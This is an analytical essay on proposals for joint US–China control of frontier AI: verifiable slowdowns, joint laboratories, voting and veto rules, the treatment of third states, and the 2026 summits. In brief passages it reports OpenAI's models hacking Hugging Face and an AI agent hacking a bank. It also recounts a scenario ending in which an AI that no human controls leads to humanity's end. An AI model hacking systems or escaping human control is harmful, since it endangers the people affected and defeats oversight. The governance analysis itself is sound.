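In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that sets out its recommended policy, "Plan A". In the scenario, the United States and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. The two countries do not merge their laboratories. The plan's aim, as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), is to have "multiple companies across multiple countries" advance slowly and safely.

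The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones. The group expects to find 98.5 per cent of the existing chips. All these chips would go into licensed data centres that both sides can audit. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would train their own models there, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together and at the same rate. Once models matched the best human experts, training would pause for about a decade so that researchers could use those models to work on alignment.

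*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a detailed critique, objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding when to raise the ceiling. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release, which Chinese regulators approve of and American regulators want to ban. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban on condition that the United States adopts one too. The critic thinks governments would hesitate to sign a deal that left such disputes to be settled by raw power. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had deliberately imposed little structure and would welcome a better proposal.

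If bargaining fails completely, the plan relies on Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The name recalls the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but here the two sides would build the threat into their own equipment. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an example in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, and their chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. According to Forethought, the threat is so central because computing power would pile up like dry tinder while the deal held down its use. If the deal then collapsed, AI could advance much faster than it would have without any deal.

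Different parts of the plan fit different categories. The two governments would have a condominium over new chips if neither could license a buyer without the other, which the plan implies but does not state. The "continue" messages also come close to a condominium, since American data centres would run only while China consented, but they are meant to punish a breach and would not settle everyday questions. The presidents' bargaining over the ceiling resembles a concert. The two powers would be a directorate towards everyone else, because other countries would follow the rules as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", in Alexander's words, in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth.

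### One project for the most advanced AI

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single laboratory as the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a global moratorium on such development by everyone else and share the benefits equitably. *Taking control* (2023) adds that the laboratory would have closed facilities and an isolated network, and that it would not need to race because compute would be limited worldwide. The proposal essentially applies Baruch's Authority and its monopoly to AI. Hausenloy and colleagues did not discuss whether a moratorium was politically feasible. They wrote of "member states" in general and assigned no particular role to China or the United States.

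A later proposal, *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, combines MAGIC with the threat of sabotage. An international organisation would control computing resources. It would at first make decisions using a procedure modelled on that of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries jointly managed those industries from 1952.

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar prefer a commercial precedent. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and manage a worldwide satellite network. Members invested money and received service, profits and technical information. The United States initially held 60.1 per cent of the votes. Intelsat reached global coverage within five years, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

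Intelsat is a flawed model for cooperation between rivals, because one American motive for founding it was to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. MacAskill and Hadshar mostly present Intelsat as a way for the United States to work with its allies.

MacAskill's more detailed version, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), would let China join later as a non-founding member, because MacAskill presumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's approval to train a model above $10^{27}$ FLOP outside it. Countries that refused to stop such training would lose all trade related to AI.

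*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, has two endings. In one, American and Chinese AI systems design a successor called Consensus-1 as a compromise between them. The two countries are nominally equals, but no human controls Consensus-1, and humanity does not survive. In the other ending, diplomats consider merging the two countries' research into an "Intelsat for AGI" or a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. They do nothing, because neither government wants to be seen giving in or trusts the other to comply.

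| Proposal | China's place | Closest label |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety research (Bucknall and colleagues) | Equal | None of the three, apart from a possible condominium over a shared cluster |
| MAGIC | Same terms as any other signatory | A wider institution, or a directorate if only a few powers joined |
| Intelsat for AGI, 2026 version | Junior member | A directorate of the nine founders |
| Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* | Equal on paper | None of the three, since neither government is in control |
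| Plan A | Equal | Condominium over chips, concert on the ceiling, directorate towards others |

Some proposals leave out both the United States and China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) recommends a partnership of "bridge powers", with CERN and Airbus as precedents.

None of these proposals describes a single laboratory that Washington and Beijing would run as equals. Such a laboratory would be the clearest example of a condominium over AI, but it could split along national lines, as the two national police forces in the New Hebrides suggest.

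### Who could pass or block a training run?

Suppose a joint project has a working model and its members must decide whether to train a more capable one. If the United States and China each have an equal veto, either can block the training run. The existing model then stays in use, so a deadlock favours whichever side prefers to wait.

Under voting by contribution, the result depends on who pays. If the United States contributes $r$ times as much as China and they are the only members, China's share of the votes is

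$$\frac{1}{1+r}.$$

With equal contributions ($r = 1$), each country has half the votes, so either can block any decision. If the United States contributes even slightly more, it wins every simple majority vote. China could still block decisions that require a two-thirds majority, but only if it had more than a third of the votes, which means $r$ must be below 2. In *AI 2027* the leading American company has five times as much compute as its Chinese rival. At that ratio China would have a sixth of the votes and could not block decisions under either rule.

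Real and proposed organisations have more members and more complicated rules.

| Rule | Who can pass the run | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal vetoes | The United States and China together | Either one |
| Intelsat's 1964 rule for important decisions | The United States with partners holding 12.5% of the votes | The United States, or partners holding more than 27.4% |
| Intelsat for AGI (2026), ordinary decision | The United States alone, with 52% | The United States alone |
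| Intelsat for AGI (2026), major decision | Members with two-thirds of the votes, including six of the nine founders | The United States, any four founders, or members with more than a third of the votes |

MacAskill's list of major decisions includes choosing the company that does the work, setting the AI's basic values and releasing a model, but not starting a training run. Washington could therefore order a new run on its own, within a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes.

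China would have little power even over major decisions. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other eight founders would share 15 per cent, all countries in good standing would share 10 per cent, and later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Even if China bought all 23 per cent and every country in the 10 per cent pool voted with it, the founders would still have 67 per cent, just over two-thirds. China therefore could not block a release, although New Zealand and three other founders could.

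Intelsat had a rule for breaking deadlocks over budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves. If there was no agreement after 60 days, the American side could carry a decision with the support of partners holding only 8.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so if all three sided with Washington, the Europeans could delay a launch but not stop it. In practice most decisions were unanimous. MacAskill's 2026 draft has no such fallback, and a US–China project with equal vetoes could not copy Intelsat's because there would be no third partner to settle the matter.

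Even with equal vetoes, the side with more chips would have more bargaining power. Either side could threaten to leave during a long deadlock and train a model alone, but that side's threat would be more credible.

### Would the leader accept an equal veto?

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI put Horinger's capacity at about 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. If each country contributed its site to a joint project, $r$ would be about 14 and China would have less than 7 per cent of the votes.

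This gap may widen. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about 1.7 times its present size. But Epoch AI also reports that the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, Horinger would have less than 3 per cent of the largest centre's capacity in early 2028. China also has trouble making chips. According to another Epoch AI analysis, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China can produce.

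Comparing two sites does not show how much computing power each country has, and Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. The gap between the countries' best models is much smaller than the gap in computing power, with the critic of Plan A putting the American lead at perhaps eight months. Allocating votes by computing power would therefore understate what China could do outside the project, which is its main source of bargaining power.

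Even so, many people in Washington would see no reason to give up the advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* opposes looser export controls because three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. A government that will not sell China these chips is unlikely to share control of a laboratory that uses them. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms of such a deal that would attract Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington would reject, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

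One reason for the leader to accept an equal share is that it insures against losing. The critic of Plan A points out that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies, and is unsure whether the American lead in AI will grow or shrink. The other reason is safety. An eight-month lead gives a company little time to stop and fix a dangerous model, and in *AI 2027* the leading American company loses its lead by doing so. In a joint project with no competitors, the members could pause for as long as they agreed to.

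Some invented numbers show how much these replies depend on what the leader believes. Suppose sole control of advanced AI is worth 100 to the United States, an equal share is worth 50, and defeat or catastrophe is worth nothing. If $q$ is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and $p$ is the chance of winning if it doesn't, racing is worth $100\,p\,(1-q)$. If a joint project has a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, an equal share in it is worth $50 \times 0.95 = 47.5$.

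| American belief | Value of racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning, 10% risk of catastrophe | 72 | Race |
| 50% chance of winning, 10% risk | 45 | Equal project |
| 80% chance of winning, 50% risk | 40 | Equal project |

A confident leader refuses, but doubt about the lead or fear of the technology can change its mind.

However, the replies support joining a project, which need not give each country an equal veto. In the first row, China has a 20 per cent chance of winning, so racing is worth only 18 to it. Both countries would gain from a project that gave China between about 19 and 24 per cent of the value. A leading country that was confident of winning would therefore offer something like MacAskill's junior membership.

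China might still refuse, because without a veto it would have to rely on the majority to honour its share. The Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1946 and kept its veto. Intelsat's members accepted American dominance partly because it was temporary, and a new agreement in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent. MacAskill's draft also provides for a new arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But the United States needed other countries to build ground stations for its satellites, or to let American companies build them, and it might need its partners much less once it had AGI.

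An equal veto is easiest to imagine when neither side is confident of winning. An *AI 2040* co-author made a related point in reply to a critic: whichever side is falling behind will want a deal more. If China caught up, Washington would have more reason to sign and Beijing would have less.

### Leaks and seizures

A joint project would let each government's scientists learn the other's methods. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises work by the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that key ideas would leak even under security like that of Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. In a joint laboratory, each partner's own staff would take the ideas home, so neither partner would need to steal them. China would probably learn more because it is behind, but the United States has more chips for applying what it learned.

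Bucknall and colleagues propose sharing only work that reveals little, which rules out building a frontier model together. MacAskill accepts that partners would reveal more to one another, but tries to prevent any one of them from taking the model for itself. Under his plan, half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them among the founders. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

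In a two-member version, each government could hold half the key. That would protect a stored model better than a running one, because chips normally need the decrypted weights to run the model. A host government that seized the building might get the decrypted weights before its partner could react. MacAskill proposes dividing the weights only "if technically feasible", and concedes that more participants could make security harder.

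### Concentrated power

Both MAGIC and MacAskill's project would have a monopoly on the most advanced AI. MacAskill wants at least a short monopoly so that the project could slow down at dangerous moments. But he considers abuse of power one of the main risks of such a project compared with regulated private companies. To reduce that risk, he proposes a coalition of democracies whose members check one another. Major decisions would include setting limits on the AI's values so that it could not be loyal to one country or person.

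This answer fits a US–China project poorly. MacAskill relies on the members being democracies, whose leaders seldom aim at dictatorship, and he prefers his plan to a UN-led one partly because it makes fewer concessions to authoritarian countries. He also admits that leaving China out could lead to a race or a conflict. If the US and China held equal vetoes, each could at least stop the other from using the AI to dominate it. The vetoes would not protect anyone else, which is why many other states want a share in such a project.

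In *AI 2027*, the members of the group in charge fear that one of them will secretly use the AI against the others, so all of them can read the logs of every conversation with the most powerful models. The public cannot read these logs.

Partly for this reason, Plan A favours many companies in several countries over a monopoly, and it would make AI research public. The plan's critic worries about the inspection system, since governments that can check every data centre could also read most of what people ask their AI systems. The plan sets aside some computing power for private use, but a commenter on the critique doubts that such protections would last. The commenter argues that for every plan that spreads power widely, there is a similar one that leaves more power with the governments and companies carrying it out, and that they would always have reason to choose that one.

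## How states outside the two are treated

The United Nations has 193 members, and the most detailed plans for US–China rule over AI would give 191 of them no real vote. Authors who accept this usually rely on an argument from capability. Few set it out in full, but it has three premises:

1. The United States and China hold most of the world's capability to build frontier AI.
2. Whoever holds that capability can limit it.
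3. Other states will follow the two, or will be too weak to matter.

If all three were true, Washington and Beijing could control the risks alone and explain the rules to everyone else afterwards. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison relied on part of this argument when they called for talks, but they also wanted other countries with advanced programmes to join the formal negotiations.

### How much the two countries hold

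Opponents of two-power rule mostly accept that the capability is concentrated. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said in Barbados that the capacity to turn AI into weapons lay with two countries and a limited number of companies, and called this extremely dangerous, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He saw the concentration as a reason to involve more states, whereas those who make the argument from capability see it as a reason to leave them out.

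It is harder to show that other states could catch up. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, the plan for a partnership of "bridge powers", estimates that Europe and its partners could probably produce frontier models in the next few years if they coordinated their computing capacity, but that keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment. It also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries outside the United States and China. That count includes a French researcher at a company in California, whose work adds to American capability while they remain there.

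Most of the capability to train frontier models seems to lie with the United States and China, though it is very unevenly divided between them when measured by computing power. The inputs they need for that training are more widely spread.

### Chips and data centres in other countries

Any agreement that counts chips would depend on the Netherlands and Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC are based. Inspectors would need help from the authorities in Taipei to track each new chip from the factory, and enforcing a ban on new chip factories elsewhere would require the Dutch government to refuse export licences. The Netherlands already restricts some sales to China, largely under American pressure. If Washington and Beijing jointly asked it to restrict sales to everyone else, it would have good reason to ask for a say in the rules.

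Taiwan is the most awkward case. Beijing claims the island as its own territory and Taipei rejects that claim, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). China would almost certainly refuse to sign a treaty that listed Taiwan as a separate state. Taiwan could therefore have no seat of its own, even though it makes most of the chips, and inspectors might have to deal with TSMC as a company or rely on Washington to represent the island.

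Countries that host data centres have a different kind of influence, because their governments decide whether inspectors may enter and can cut off the electricity. In Plan A, the scenario in which nearly all American data centres end up in Mongolia, the Mongolian government would have that power over most of America's AI. Chinese companies rent computing power in some host countries, a practice that the American chip rule of November 2026 is meant to curb.

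None of these countries needs a frontier model of its own to make a US–China limit easier or harder to enforce.

### Companies and downloadable models

Private companies hold most of the capability credited to the two states in this argument. Guterres said in Barbados that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons". But a government can still take control quickly. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models came back on 1 July, almost three weeks later, but the order had shown that Washington could decide who used them.

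Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. The US and China could agree to stop the release of stronger models, but they could not recall the copies people already have. Those copies don't improve by themselves, although anyone with enough chips can train them further.

Some third parties see open models as protection. Clement Delangue heads Hugging Face, which hosts such models and was hacked by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), he told the UN Security Council on 23 September that his team first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open model from China. He concluded that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. His business depends on open models, so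 he is not a neutral witness. Still, a US–China ban on publishing weights would have deprived his team of the model that worked.

The claim that holders can limit the capability is true of models not yet trained, but not of those already in circulation.

### Would other states follow?

The third premise combines two predictions. A state might follow the two powers because it depends on them, or they might safely ignore it because it has nothing they need. The second prediction clearly doesn't fit the Netherlands.

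Dependence can also drive states away. Two days after the American order on Anthropic's models, the European AI Forum, an advocacy group that had given similar warnings for years, called for an immediate summit on AI sovereignty in *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026). Governments have begun to plan for a cut-off too. In *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, compares computing power to emergency stocks and says that a country should know where it comes from, who controls it and what happens if access ends. She adds that this has nothing to do with the race for frontier AI. Even modest computing power of its own would make it easier for Finland to refuse a rule it disliked, without needing a model to rival the best American one.

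A memo presented by Uppsala University (2026) describes three options for mid-sized economies. They can adopt foreign systems and depend on the states that control them, limit their use of AI and risk falling irreversibly behind, or pool their resources and build models together. A US–China agreement that rationed access would make the first option worse and so the third more attractive. Mid-sized economies might comply with such an agreement for a few years but eventually form a new competitor.

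At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). This concern could lead their governments to support strict limits, but it does not mean they would accept limits written by the United States and China.

The argument from capability shows that a limit on frontier AI cannot work if either the United States or China rejects it, but not that their agreement would be enough.

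### Four kinds of treatment

A US–China arrangement can treat a third state in four ways.

| Treatment | What the third state gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | No seat, and no new duty | The incident channel of September 2026 is for the two governments only. |
| Consulted | A hearing, but no effective vote | Plan A would make other countries observers. |
| Invited on equal terms | The same rights and duties as the two | Sun Chenghao would encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. |
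| Bound without consent | A duty or penalty it did not accept | Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would deny chips to non-members and, in the last resort, allow attacks on their data centres. |

An arrangement is a directorate if it binds other states without their consent. Excluding them is not enough, since a concert or a condominium can also do that. Exclusion does little harm as long as the United States and China regulate only themselves, but it becomes more serious when an AI system causes damage abroad and nobody is required to warn the affected country.

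The treatments can overlap. Plan A, for example, would consult other countries and also expect them to follow the rules. An invitation that looks equal on paper can also be unequal in practice. Any state could join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but most had to join as states without nuclear weapons. Under William MacAskill's plan for a joint AGI project, a late member could buy votes, but never enough to block a decision. Whether an invitation is equal can therefore be judged by what the new member could prevent.

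### What Washington and Beijing say

US President Donald Trump has used the term "G2" for a world run by the United States and China. On 30 October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, he announced on social media that the G2 would be "convening shortly", and he used the term again after the meeting. China's foreign ministry did not adopt it. Asked about it, a spokesperson said that the two countries could shoulder responsibility together as major countries, and that China would practise multilateralism and work for a multipolar world.

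The exchange over the term "G2" offers little evidence about AI, because the Busan meeting was mainly about trade. Trump used the term for a meeting of two leaders and attached no rule or institution to it. In its reply, Beijing accepted that the two countries have a special responsibility but avoided a name that would have offended most other countries.

In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Roytburg points out that Trump's Treasury secretary was proposing the incident channel with China in the same week. A government can consistently oppose worldwide control and want a direct line to its main rival, because the line does not limit its freedom of action.

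*中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives a long version of the question about the new dialogue put to China's foreign ministry on 28 September. The reporter said that China had favoured a broad, multilateral approach with ethical guidelines and procedures to keep AI under human control, whereas the United States preferred a narrow one, limited to safety and to alerts between particular parties. The reporter added that the new mechanism looked more like the American approach, and asked whether China was changing its position and whether the mechanism was enough to govern AI worldwide.

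The Chinese Foreign Ministry's official English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 28, 2026* (2026), includes only the second half of that question. Guo Jiakun named the United Nations as "the main channel" but did not say whether China had moved towards the American approach. He called the bilateral dialogue an important pathway towards AI "for good and for all", so he evidently saw no conflict between it and the UN. Describing the UN as the main channel leaves room for others, and his answer would not rule out a narrow US–China agreement that both governments later took to the UN.

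In July 2026 China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. According to Roytburg, the organisation presents itself to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member of the organisation, warned against letting safety measures turn into "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a reference to American export controls, but the warning applies just as well to the chip restrictions in several treaty proposals.

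The organisation gives China something to lose from a directorate. If Beijing joined Washington in deciding which states could have advanced chips, it would be doing what its partners had just warned against. However, China could also use the organisation as a bloc to bring its partners into an agreement it had already made with the United States.

### The three-power declaration of November 2026

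On 19 November 2026 Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). A short introduction commits them to "maintaining strategic stability and international security", and four points follow:

1. As permanent members of the Security Council, they committed themselves to reforming the United Nations so that it responds better to global challenges.
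2. They intend to produce and supply more refined fuel, which they say will help every country.
3. They hold that state consent and the immunity of officials are of paramount importance, and that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction.
4. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

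The declaration is close to a concert in form. Three great powers consulted and agreed on a text by consensus, without creating any authority over others. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said they would keep coordinating at working level, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration restrains the three powers less than the Concert of Europe restrained its members. None of the three gave up anything specific, and Putin said the text set no ambitious goals and would force nobody to comply.

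The points on the United Nations and the court concern institutions whose members include other states. The three powers cannot rewrite the UN Charter alone, since an amendment needs two-thirds of all members, including Britain and France. None of the three belongs to the International Criminal Court, which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest, yet the declaration tells the court how to use its powers. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, found this point the most interesting and summed it up as "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." The point leans towards a directorate, although the declaration threatens no penalty.

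Reuters reported that the trip raised new questions among American allies about Trump's closeness to Xi and Putin, and that European allies met in Berlin the same day. Charles Schumer, the Senate's leading Democrat, called the summit "a historic embarrassment". AsiaOne reported that analysts found the declaration vague.

The joint text does not mention AI. The guardrails that Trump mentioned afterwards came up in his separate discussion with Xi. Even the point on nuclear risk leaves out the principle of human control that Xi had affirmed with Joe Biden in Lima two years earlier, so Russia has not accepted that principle by signing.

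The declaration shows that the three leaders can agree on a joint text, but it is little evidence that great-power management of AI is coming. They may have left AI out because they disagreed, because Russia matters less in AI than in nuclear weapons, or because Washington and Beijing prefer to discuss it only with each other. The allies' unease is also about Ukraine and Trump's relations with Putin, so it cannot be counted as opposition to a US–China agreement on AI, but it suggests how allies might react if they learned about such an agreement only after it was made.

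### Guterres's call and the Paris Call

At the close of a special summit on AI safety that the UN and the Barbadian government co-hosted in Bridgetown, Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not apply the rules on their own.

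allAfrica, which carries the UN's own news report, quotes Guterres as asking member states to "begin discussions", but Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged them to develop the framework within a year. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks. He wanted them to use two new UN bodies, a scientific panel that gives all countries the same evidence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country has a voice.

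Guterres's proposal would have all states negotiate, so it would be neither a concert nor a directorate. But he named no decision rule, inspectorate or penalty, and he cannot make governments negotiate. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to carry the idea forward. Trump's rejection of a "globalist scheme" is a bad sign for the proposal. China's support for the UN as the main channel is more encouraging, though it does not amount to an endorsement of this framework.

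Small states at Bridgetown also wanted protections they could use on their own. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed with an interviewer that an AI company should pay when its agent hacks a local bank, and that her government needed an emergency "kill switch" for the company's models. She wanted the switch to be a condition of sale. Barbados could set such a condition without taking part in US–China talks, though a country of fewer than 300,000 people may struggle to impose it on a large company. The summit also proposed shared regional pools of chips, which would give poorer countries a basic level of computing power.

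European governments took a different approach. In September 2026, Finland's president published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). In it, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

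On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, followed with a declaration that companies could sign as well, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the full text. The signatories promise to:

- build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish findings that are not sensitive
- share information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control
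- give whistleblowers safe channels

Developers also promise to install mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. The declaration acknowledges the danger that users will remove safeguards from open-weight models, but it also aims to preserve the benefits of open development. It does not say what should happen when safety and openness conflict.

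Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Sources differ on the number of signatories. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's list has nine of each, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone among the additional countries. Two weeks later, Macron gave the totals as 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders.

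CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. The declaration sets no shared limit on risk and provides for outside evaluation of models only "where appropriate". Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, so third states obtained promises from leading American developers without an agreement with the US government. No Chinese company appears on the Dutch list or in Stanciuc's report, and the same approach may not work in China.

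Macron also told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to enter markets. If his partners required this, mid-sized states would be imposing rules on companies from two powers that had not agreed to those rules. This would reverse the consent problem, although a company could avoid the rules by staying out of those markets.

### Can a deal for two widen later?

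The legitimacy objection is that states should have a say in rules that affect them. Guterres told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that all countries should take part in governing AI, not just "a handful of countries or companies", according to UN News' *Guterres* (2026). Mottley said small states often get no chance to share their view of the rules. The UN's first Global Dialogue that month included 111 countries that had never joined any discussion on AI before.

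Defenders of a narrow deal can reply that third states have not consented to the present situation either. Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, said that an experiment was being run on societies "without a plan and without consent". If the two countries where most of the experimenters work agreed to restrain them, people in Barbados would be safer, and their government would lose no vote it now has. Two governments can also reach agreement faster than 193. On this view, the two should make the rules first, and others should join once the rules work.

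The reply is convincing for a deal in which the United States and China limit only themselves. It is much weaker for a deal that also restricts what others may buy or build, because third states would face those limits from the first day but be offered a say only later.

Earlier institutions give some reason to doubt promises to include other states later, because widening membership proved easier than redistributing power. Nearly all the world's states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the number of recognized nuclear-weapon states stayed at five. The Security Council grew from eleven members to fifteen in 1965, but the same five kept their vetoes. Intelsat is a more encouraging precedent, because its 1973 agreement reduced the American vote.

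A deal can also start with many countries and only a few subjects. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the Security Council in September starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then building systems to verify them, and later adding a global alert system. This would avoid the legitimacy objection but put off the hardest question between Washington and Beijing, how fast to develop frontier models.

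If the two did begin alone, whether the deal widened would depend on its clauses. Suppose they wrote:

Any state that accepts the limits and inspections becomes a member with one vote. Changes to the limits need two-thirds of the votes, including those of both founders. The members may penalise outsiders only after ten other states have joined.

The first sentence prevents either founder from keeping a state out. The voting rule matters more. With $n$ members, the founders need

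$$\frac{2n}{3} - 2$$

votes from the others, rounded up. With three members that is none, so the founders could ignore the newcomer. With twelve members they would need six of the other ten, and any five could stop them. Each founder would keep its veto, which is probably the least that either would accept.

The last sentence gives the founders a reason to recruit other states. Without it, they could enforce their rules against everyone while keeping membership open only in theory. A harsher version would end the whole agreement if too few states joined, but then a founder that no longer wanted the limits could escape them by discouraging applicants.

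Other clauses would make joining worthwhile. The founders could promise to warn any country affected by an AI incident, member or not. They could also promise to sell chips to members for permitted uses, which would partly address Pakistan's fear of being denied access. The words "any state" would also have to change, because China would not let them cover Taiwan. The World Trade Organization solved the same problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory".

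Washington and Beijing would have little reason to add such clauses unprompted, since each one reduces their control. Countries whose help they need could demand the clauses as a condition of cooperating, and would have the most leverage before the deal was signed. The Dutch government could grant export licences only if the agreement was open for other states to join. Barbados has nothing comparable to withhold, so it would depend on the Dutch asking for membership to be open to every state.
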